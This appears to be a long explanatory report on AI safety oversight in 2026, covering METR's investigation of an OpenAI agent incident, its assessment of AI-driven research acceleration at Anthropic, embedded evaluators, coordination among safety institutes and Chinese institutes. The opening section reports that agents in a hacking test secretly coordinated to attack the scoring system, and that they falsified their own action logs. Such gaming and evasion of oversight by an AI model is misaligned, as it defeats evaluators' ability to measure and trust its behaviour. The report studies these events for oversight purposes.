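The first visit, two days at the end of July, was meant to be the only one. The researchers then had questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, so OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report to the company, they pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set during another two-day visit in mid-August. The final material consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

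Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents taking a test of hacking skills had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and the agents looked together for a way to get a passing score anyway. About 700 of them joined an attack that seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined even though their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

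Agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers checked contained successful falsification, all of it small-scale. Transcripts were one of the investigation's two main sources, and investigators of future incidents may not be able to rely on them as much.

The researchers could not read over a thousand extremely long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as "often-unreliable". Until the third visit, they also thought a term that appeared throughout the messages meant a phase of a project, when it was the name of one of the leading agents. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, this mistake might have ended up in the published report.

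OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. This scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence. The researchers could therefore establish much of what the agents did in early July, but little about how OpenAI came to train models that behaved this way. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and had no mandate to check its claims.

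According to The Decoder, METR thought a thorough investigation would require researchers to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepted that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and its August report is a good example of one.

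The redactions had little effect on the conclusions. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version and removed some numbers, and the researchers paraphrased some of the other passages. More worryingly, Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this had affected their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive claims. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which sentences it changed.

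### Research acceleration at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave METR more than it had expected. The data included scores for unreleased models, though METR neither asked for nor received permission to use those models.

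Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but this accounted only for uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

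METR also fitted the trend to models from all developers and got only 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did. A slow period before October 2025 could also have made the later growth look faster than it was.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, but called this estimate very uncertain. Anthropic's employees disagreed with one another. One told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring had probably mattered most. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their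 own work. METR was right to give these answers little weight, because a researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for a training run.

The assessment shows what an evaluator can learn from internal documents. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the factor might plausibly be higher than 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Although the public statement was not false, it gave a different impression from the private report.

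Anthropic's safety framework contains an early warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. The published scores are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a threefold one, and readers cannot check the evidence that persuaded METR to estimate about a twofold acceleration. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

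Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The concern about helping other companies go faster has merit, because publishing ways to speed up AI development could increase the risk that METR was studying. But Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to withhold the same details, and an outsider cannot tell which reason lay behind any one redaction.

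### Evaluators inside the company

While that work was under way, Anthropic said on 15 October 2026 that it had begun a more permanent arrangement, giving a METR team continuing, employee-like access to the company. Outside assessors with this kind of access are called embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish all safety-relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are meant to see this information and publish their conclusions, with whatever evidence they can share. Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment in September, and had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains a similar pledge.

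Anthropic gave a six-person team from METR, a third-party evaluator, company hardware and desks. The team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

The earlier terms were much weaker, as a METR review from the same month shows. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or stop its publication, but made no redactions. After receiving Anthropic's comments, the reviewers made small changes to wording, clarified some points and improved part of their methodology, but kept their conclusions. They expected different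 terms in future. For the assessment of research acceleration, Anthropic's right to redact covered only non-public information. A guaranteed right to publish a conclusion strengthens an evaluator's position, but the conclusion is less persuasive if the company can still remove the evidence for it.

Continuing access should also help evaluators who don't know what to ask for, because someone who works in the building for months will hear about projects that no agreement mentions. But evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may gradually adopt their assumptions. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, noted that the arrangement raised questions about independent oversight and transparency.

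Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, it works with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm. It was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had attacked.

Anthropic's September 2026 agreement with Accenture is commercial. Accenture's evaluators will work inside Anthropic, attacking new models to find weaknesses, assessing alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic will pay for this directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic itself said that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture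 is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so its staff will be evaluating a company that is both a client and an important supplier.

Accenture earns tens of billions of dollars a year and would survive losing this contract, but the managers in charge of the evaluation team, who would have to approve an unwelcome finding, might lose their jobs. METR cannot easily match Accenture's resources. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, while METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. If Anthropic's paid evaluators greatly outnumber its unpaid ones, the company will have more influence over what people come to expect from an assessment. Stanciuc also points out that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

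### METR's rules and the doubts about its independence

METR refuses money from AI companies and from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts free use of models. The investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth. At Anthropic, METR used its free allowance mostly to analyse data. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in the relevant report.

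This policy was tested in the Anthropic assessment, because one member of the team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the same conflict reviewed that person's work. Readers can take a disclosed conflict into account, but they cannot tell from the disclosure how the prospect of a job affected the way someone conducted an interview, if it did.

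SE Gyges questions METR's independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, citing its social ties to Anthropic, its small staff and Anthropic's ability to revoke its access. The evidence supports each point to some degree. People in AI safety often know one another and move between the same employers, as the job offer illustrates. METR's website lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders, and they have to cover several developers. METR has acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions, and the footnote about the OpenAI investigation shows that this concern can affect what its researchers write.

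METR has nevertheless criticized Anthropic publicly. In May 2026 METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected in particular to a staff survey on AI use, which had a small sample and poorly framed questions and, in METR's view, provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR much broader access five months later.

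One exchange of this kind does not settle the dispute. METR criticised the argument that the current risk was low, but did not directly contradict that conclusion. A finding that Anthropic should stop training a model worth billions of dollars would be a much harder test. No evaluator has yet published such a finding against a company that could end its access the next day, so it is too early to say whether either side would stick to the arrangement. More institutes with their own access would help, because a developer could less easily replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one, and a small team's mistakes would be more likely to be noticed.

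### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

An auditor checks specific claims against an agreed standard. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make such claims about loss of control, so the discussion about auditors skips a step. The companies' statements are too general to confirm or refute, no company covers all the important questions, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control.

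For now, Cotra would therefore have outside investigators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about a risk, looking for evidence in many ways and publishing as much of it as they can. The results could lead to the shared standards that auditors need before they can check a company.

Cotra thinks publication would have three benefits. First, developers would learn from one another. Researchers at AI companies already read their competitors' reports for ideas on training and monitoring, but rarely find enough detail to copy a method. Second, scientists outside the industry could take part. They could suffer from a loss of control like anyone else but have much less to gain from faster development, so they would probably want stricter standards. Third, people could judge whether an evaluator's investigation was careful or lenient, which they can't do if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

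The OpenAI investigation did well by this standard. The published report has a methods section but omits the researchers' code and the instructions they gave their AI systems. Cotra believes that a careful reader can interpret its findings about as well as the people who wrote it. METR's assessment of Anthropic, six weeks after Cotra's essay, fell much further short of the standard.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also the most serious objection to Cotra's proposal. The essay is mainly about safety practices, which competitors should copy. Evidence about research acceleration is different, because a competitor might learn which methods work from the numbers a scientist would need to check METR's estimate. Companies could exchange such evidence privately, but Cotra notes that people have tried this and found it very difficult. Alternatively, two or three evaluators could read the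 same confidential material separately and publish their estimates. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluators, but would know whether they agreed.

### Bank supervisors and financial auditors

Banking and accounting have dealt with similar conflicts for much longer. The table compares METR with US bank supervisors and the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges.

| | METR | Bank supervisors | Financial auditors |
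|---|---|---|---|
| **Payment** | Donations and a small public contract; free model use from developers | Often compulsory fees from banks | Fees from the company, approved by a committee of independent directors |
| **Legal powers** | None; access depends on agreements | Can demand records, question staff under oath, fine banks and order changes | Cannot compel a company to cooperate, but it must publish audited accounts |
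| **Liability** | Mainly loss of reputation | The government has broad immunity for supervisory judgements | Investors can sue, and a regulator can fine or bar the firm |

Bank supervision shows that an examiner can be funded by an industry without being beholden to it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets most of its funding from fees on the national banks it supervises, and a bank cannot withhold its fee because it dislikes a finding. But in 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from this office to another federal supervisor by changing its legal form, and the new supervisor gained a large source of fees. A pooled fund for AI evaluators would need to prevent developers from choosing their own examiner in the same way.

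Supervisors also work inside large banks for long periods, much as METR's team now works at Anthropic. To limit the temptation of a job offer, American law bars many senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave government. METR could write a similar rule into its employment contracts, but that might make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts.

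Like a financial auditor, Accenture is paid by the company it examines. A bad audit can ruin an auditor, which gives auditors a strong reason to resist their clients. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after its work for the energy company Enron. The Supreme Court later overturned its criminal conviction, but its clients had already left. In 2002 Congress also created a public body to inspect auditors and made it illegal for a company's officers to mislead them. AI evaluators face no such inspections, and until state audit laws take effect, developers can usually do without an evaluator.

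Greater liability could make evaluators more careful, but one lawsuit might bankrupt a small non-profit such as METR, and the work would then go to large firms that can afford insurance. Evaluators might also word their findings more cautiously, which would be a loss because METR's assessment of Anthropic was valuable mainly because it gave a number despite the uncertainty.

Bank supervision gives only limited support to Anthropic's view that experts can examine confidential evidence on the public's behalf. Bank supervisors keep most of their detailed findings secret, but they can order a bank to change its behaviour, so they do not depend on public pressure as METR does. They also use published rules to calculate how much capital a bank holds and needs. AI developers and evaluators have no agreed way to calculate the risk of losing control of an AI system.

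## How institutes coordinate across borders

The institutes are about a hundred mostly small organisations with no common headquarters or rules. They keep in touch because people move between them, share offices, join the same calls and sign the same documents. These links have spread research methods widely but have done less to produce a common strategy, because the institutes disagree about whether anyone should be building more powerful AI.

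### Training programmes

Training programmes probably create the most lasting links, since former fellows keep their contacts for years. Each MATS intake has about 100 mentors from institutes, AI companies and government bodies. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers (MATS, 2026). A language model screened out clearly unqualified applicants and graded others. The best 600 or so could then apply to individual mentors, who ranked them.

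GovAI runs three-month fellowships in governance research. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), applications nearly doubled in a year to 18,000, and 81 fellows took part, though the director's introduction gives the number as 74. Two groups worked in London and one in Washington, GovAI's first there. GovAI planned to take about 100 fellows in 2026.

Most participants stay in the field. MATS has trained 631 researchers since late 2021, and 75% of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. MATS earlier reported 80%, and the figure may have fallen only because many recent fellows are still studying or looking for work. At GovAI, about 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including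 technical AI safety.

These figures are weaker evidence of the training's effect than they seem. MATS accepts one applicant in 18 and GovAI fewer than one in 200, so many of the people they pick would have found another way into the field. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, it warned that the 123 who replied were probably the more successful and engaged ones. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. This suggests that, for many of them, part of the benefit was becoming known to employers.

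Individual careers illustrate how fellows move between countries, though the evidence above does not show how many do. After MATS, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi worked for METR on tests of GPT-4 before its release, then co-founded PRISM Eval, a French company that automates the search for weaknesses in AI models. Jay Bailey returned to Australia after the programme and later worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research in London, says the organisation "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because founders need to know and trust one another before they start an organisation.

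Borders still limit where people can work. MATS holds most of its programme in Berkeley, but the job listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* offers London as a fallback for people who cannot get an American visa.

### Shared offices and workshops

Two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), serve the field's main hubs. A three-person group there can ask the people at the next desk how they ran an experiment, which matters because much practical knowledge about testing models never appears in papers. Shared offices also help new organisations start. In the winter of 2024–25, a London incubator worked with eleven new organisations, whose founders came from around the world. In Catalyze's *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations*, the organisers thanked LISA's staff for their help.

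Workshops connect people who live far apart. FAR.AI holds alignment workshops in different cities, where researchers from universities, companies and institutes present unfinished work. One took place in Singapore in April 2025, the same week as the conference on research priorities described below. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell helped to found, organises larger conferences. It tries to bring together people who worry about losing control of AI and people who worry about present harms such as discrimination and surveillance.

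AI Safety Connect brings researchers and diplomats together. It began at the Paris AI summit in early 2025 and has since held events alongside other summits. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* lists Russell, Jaan Tallinn and the Malaysian minister Gobind Singh Deo as speakers at its session in New Delhi.

It is hard to know what such meetings achieve. If one leads to a joint paper, the participants might have written it anyway, and a conversation that stops someone from wasting six months on a bad idea leaves no record.

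### Standing groups

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can break into computer networks on its own, dozens of AI safety and governance organisations separately followed the news, decided whether to respond and wrote responses. Founders Pledge believes this led to duplicated work, missed opportunities and contradictory public messages. It gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit that runs standing groups for roughly 130 organisations concerned with AI policy and biosecurity. The groups exchange information and try to agree on strategy before the next major event. Other organisations had started two of the international groups but could not keep them going.

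Future Matters had earlier proposed a more formal international network, whose members would pay dues, adopt common policy positions and campaign together. It based the idea on the Climate Action Network, which has 1,900 member organisations in 130 countries. Future Matters sought €300,000 for the first year on the funding site Manifund, where the proposal is listed as *International AI Safety & Ethics Network*. It raised nothing there, although individual donors had already given €155,000.

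The proposal used Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 as an example of what goes wrong without a network. It argued that institutes and campaigners could have presented common principles for international regulation, but they hardly coordinated, and governments and AI companies dominated the news. Kyle Gracey, a consultant at Future Matters, reports, however, that the organisation helped convene communications staff from American and European advocacy groups before the summit to agree on key messages.

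Other groups are more loosely organised. The Center for Existential Safety holds a monthly video call for leaders of organisations that work on threats to human survival. Twenty-six people attended one of these, the *Existential Safety Strategy Coordination Call*, and each had 15 to 60 seconds to report news before the general discussion. The Pro-Human AI Coalition is larger, with more than 50 organisations on four continents. Its steering committee includes Mila and the Future of Life Institute, and one of its projects is to help countries other than the United States and China coordinate their AI strategies.

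The main evidence that these groups are needed comes from the people who run or fund them. There is no public record yet of a standing group improving the response to a model release. Contradictory messages can also come from disagreements that a shared calendar will not resolve, rather than from poor coordination. For example, one institute may think a new model calls for better testing while another thinks nobody should have built it.

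### The Singapore Consensus

Agreement on research has been easier. In April 2025 more than 100 researchers, officials and company employees from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss which AI safety problems deserved priority. Eight scientists had prepared a draft, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report* and about a dozen existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government institute. Participants commented on it in several rounds, and the organisers tried to keep the points that diverse researchers broadly agreed on.

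The result, by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sorts technical research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** measures how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes the design of secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model thoroughly without being able to steal it.
- **Development** covers deciding exactly how a system should behave, building it to do so and verifying that it does.
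- **Control** means monitoring a system once it exists and intervening when it misbehaves.

The scheme follows the engineering principle of defence in depth, in which each layer of protection should catch some of the failures that the others miss. The boundaries are not strict. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could belong to development or control, depending on whether it counts as part of the system.

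Song and colleagues also looked for research that competitors would gain from sharing. They compared AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete but share safety information. One of their examples is the risk threshold, a measurable point at which a developer must act. A company gives away little by telling a rival where it has set such a threshold and why.

Participants included people from METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, Tsinghua University and several other Chinese research organisations, along with Malo Bourgon of MIRI and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They could all work on one document partly because it left out research on policy. People who want to stop AI development can still agree with those paid to speed it up that better tests would be useful.

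The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, followed another meeting in May 2026 and had contributors from 13 countries. It made societal resilience, previously the last part of the control chapter, a separate area because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. This area includes patching critical software faster and reporting serious incidents. A new companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it.

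Employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei joined the group for the second edition, giving it more support from Chinese industry. But the list of contributors no longer lists anyone as affiliated with METR, Redwood, Apollo or MIRI, all of which had people at the first meeting. The institutes that do much of the best-known work on evaluation and control therefore had a smaller part in the second edition, though this may only be because their people were busy.

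There is little public evidence that funders have used either edition to decide which research to support. In 2026 the contributors still described this as a hope. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, had an employee at the first conference, but it drew on its own group of experts for the 2026 funding priorities in *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026). Among institutes, FAR.AI lists *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* with its own research, which shows that it is proud of its contribution but not that it changed its plans. Any effect would be hard to detect, because the first edition combined existing agendas and a funder could follow the same priorities without having read it.

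The 2026 contributors also acknowledged that a list of research priorities cannot give developers a strong enough reason to use safety methods. Developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods that already existed, but they lacked such a reason.

### Four public statements

Public statements ask governments or companies to act, so they reveal disagreements that a research agenda can avoid. Four have drawn particular attention. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI in May 2023. In September 2025 the French Centre for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence a month later, and employees of AI companies issued *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026.

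| Statement | Who signed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| **Extinction risk**, May 2023 | Hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | That the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
| **AI Red Lines**, September 2025 | More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations | An international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, with means of enforcing it |
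| **Superintelligence**, October 2025 | More than 100,000 people, including leading AI scientists, politicians and celebrities | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it |
| ***Pacing the Frontier***, July 2026 | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies | American support for an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development |

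The heads of the leading companies could sign the 2023 statement because it committed them to nothing and did not specify who should act, how or by when. The call for red lines set a deadline but left governments to decide where the lines should go, so people with different fears could support it. The superintelligence statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which several companies say they are trying to build. The executives who had signed the 2023 statement did not sign this one.

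*Pacing the Frontier* regained some of that support with a more modest request. Its signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signatures on 28 July, and 37 more people have signed since then.

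Their request resembles the "off switch" in MIRI's second-best plan. MIRI wants the switch because it expects to need it soon, whereas an OpenAI employee could sign the statement believing that nobody will ever have to use it. Both would support work on verifying that a rival has slowed down. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on the statement that companies should start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

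A large number of signatures shows that a view is common, or at least respectable, among the people who were asked, but it is a poor measure of how strongly they hold it. Signing takes little effort, and none of the four statements requires signatories to do anything if governments ignore it.

### Pausing, racing carefully and working with companies

The deepest disagreement is over whether careful developers should keep building. Supporters of a pause think that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, so a careful company that builds one is nearly as dangerous as a careless one. Others accept that the danger is serious but think a careful developer should keep building the most advanced models, because if it stopped alone, a less careful rival would take its place and safety researchers would lose access to those models. Much depends on whether an international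 agreement is possible. People who think it is have less reason to accept a race between developers, while those who think it is impossible believe a pause would benefit the least responsible competitor.

People who agree on a pause can still disagree about whether to work with the companies. METR and Redwood test company models and investigate incidents by invitation. In 2025 GovAI's researchers gave developers feedback on their safety frameworks. Such work can lead to changes within weeks, while a law may take years. But an institute may become reluctant to offend the company that gives it access, as METR's researchers admitted in their report on OpenAI.

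Campaigners argue that expert advice alone will fail. PauseAI, which had raised only about $600,000 since 2023, described a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its arguments but said she could not act without public support. The group concludes that somebody has to build that support. The anecdote fits what is generally known about politicians' incentives, but PauseAI told it while arguing for its own importance to the field. Public pressure can also produce hasty laws and may make companies less willing to give outsiders access.

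The campaigners have looked for allies well outside AI research. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, along with PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Such an alliance can reach voters who have never heard of METR, but its members may want different things. A union worried about jobs, for example, might accept a deal on employment that does nothing about loss of control over AI.

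A similar difference divides safety institutes from older digital rights groups, which tend to put discrimination and surveillance first. Future Matters thought this division was the most likely to break up its proposed network. It also feared that a badly run attempt to unite the two sides could worsen relations between them.

No organisation can settle these disputes by giving orders. Studying AI safety requires no licence that a regulator could revoke. The institutes answer to their own boards under the laws of different countries, and any of them can leave a coalition whose position it dislikes. Even the Singapore contributors gave their views as individuals, so the first edition does not commit METR or OpenAI to anything. Future Matters takes no positions on particular policies, which helps it stay neutral but leaves it with nothing to enforce.

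The large funders come closest to having such power. Coefficient Giving could make grants conditional on a common standard for evaluations, and many institutes would have to comply. It would then decide for most of the field, including on questions where its judgement may be wrong.

### Shared methods and uniform thinking

Two laboratories can run the same test on the same model and get different scores, and nobody can tell why if they did not record the conditions. Without a standard format for such records, an institute in Paris cannot easily build on work from Berkeley and may end up repeating it. The EvalEval Coalition, which has 400 members, has designed such a format. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has adopted it, and Founders Pledge gave the coalition $63,000 to build a public site where people can compare results.

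If everyone relies on one method, they all share its errors. For example, many people's expectations about AI progress now rest on METR's time horizons, which depend on one organisation's collection of tasks. Similarly, if models learn to recognise a popular kind of scheming test, ten institutes that use it will all be too optimistic, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

The way people enter the field may also narrow its ideas. For its main experimental track in summer 2026, MATS based 50% of an applicant's score on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. It then multiplied the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in a subject neighbouring the projects they had applied for, and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. An applicant with 80 out of 100 in every category would keep a total of 80 if their experience was directly relevant, but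 drop to 64 if it was in a distant subject. This is sensible for a 12-week programme, which has no time to teach a subject from the beginning, but it also makes it harder for an able biologist or economist to get in and question what others take for granted.

Employers then add to the effect by hiring people their acquaintances recommend. MATS Research found in interviews that most technical organisations currently want people who can quickly run experiments within an established line of research. Many expected that within two years they would have a greater need for people who can start a new one, because AI will do more of the routine experiments. If they are right, the field is now selecting for a skill it will soon need less.

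The institutes disagree about a pause, and their research is fairly varied, from ARC's mathematics to Apollo's staged deceptions. MATS has tracks for theory, security and biological risks. But the institutes may still share assumptions that none of them notices, such as which dangers matter most or what counts as good evidence. Outsiders are better placed to see these assumptions, and a later section discusses what an ethnographer found.

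The risk to the institutes' independence depends on what they share. A common format for reporting results barely reduces it, because they can still run completely different tests. Shared mentors, funders and hiring networks matter more because they affect which questions people think of asking. A programme could offset this by reserving a few places for strong applicants from distant subjects, then check some years later whether they had produced anything the others had not.

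## Chinese institutes and unofficial dialogues with Western scientists

Most links between AI safety institutes connect North America and Europe. Chinese researchers work on the same problems, but few Chinese organisations are as independent of government as METR or GovAI. Even so, some of China's best-known computer scientists have met Western colleagues five times since 2023 to draft joint warnings about advanced AI.

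### What "non-governmental" means in China

University presidents in China are generally Communist Party officials, and university research priorities follow national goals. Professors also routinely advise the leadership. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, Singer, Elmgren and Guest describe academics as one of the main routes by which policy ideas reach the Party. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the Party's aims for AI seriously constrain individual scientists and companies.

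A Chinese institute can therefore have its own staff and choose many of its own research questions, but it would find it hard to campaign against government policy as PauseAI does in Europe. Ministers may already consult its director, though, and few Western institutes have that kind of access.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation led by Brian Tse, is probably the closest Chinese equivalent of an independent institute. It hosts safety forums at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the country's main AI event, and evaluates the risks of frontier models. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia works closely with state-backed laboratories. It also writes much of the English-language coverage of Chinese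 AI safety, so foreigners often learn about the field from an organisation that works in it.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is closer to the state. Singer and colleagues compare it to a government AI safety institute for the city of Beijing, and it appears to test Chinese models. Its director, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy, and has warned the UN Security Council about human extinction. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists the institute, Zeng's department at the Academy and a Beijing laboratory for "Safe AI and Superalignment" as one group of contributors, and an outsider would find it hard to tell the three apart.

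### How China got its AI safety association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing organisations that represents China abroad and advises its government. Its members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and research bodies under the industry ministry. It is too close to the state to count as an independent institute, but it exists largely because of a few academics and a retired diplomat.

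Singer and colleagues trace the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute to scientists who began worrying about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. After Britain invited China to its AI summit in November 2023, some of these scientists wanted a Chinese counterpart to the new British and American institutes. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in reply to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. A month later, the Party leadership adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. It did not mention an institute, but groups in Beijing and Shanghai were soon competing to become one, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese institute.

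CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Because it was a network, the government did not have to choose between competing institutions. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, introduced it internationally, although its website did not mention her. China was initially left out of the international network of government institutes, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets CnAISDA as a bid to join.

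The association did not test models as the British institute does. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff, researchers or budget of its own. Its website was only in English, and its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in the Chinese one. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably backed it mainly to take part in international discussions.

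CnAISDA became somewhat more active within China in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference describes how CnAISDA organised the conference's first plenary session on AI safety. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, publicly confirmed that the government had supported CnAISDA's creation. A new version of voluntary safety commitments was also released at the session. By then 22 companies had signed the commitments, up from 17. Signatories promise to set up safety teams and test their models, but their disclosures about their practices were still fairly generic.

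### What Chinese groups research

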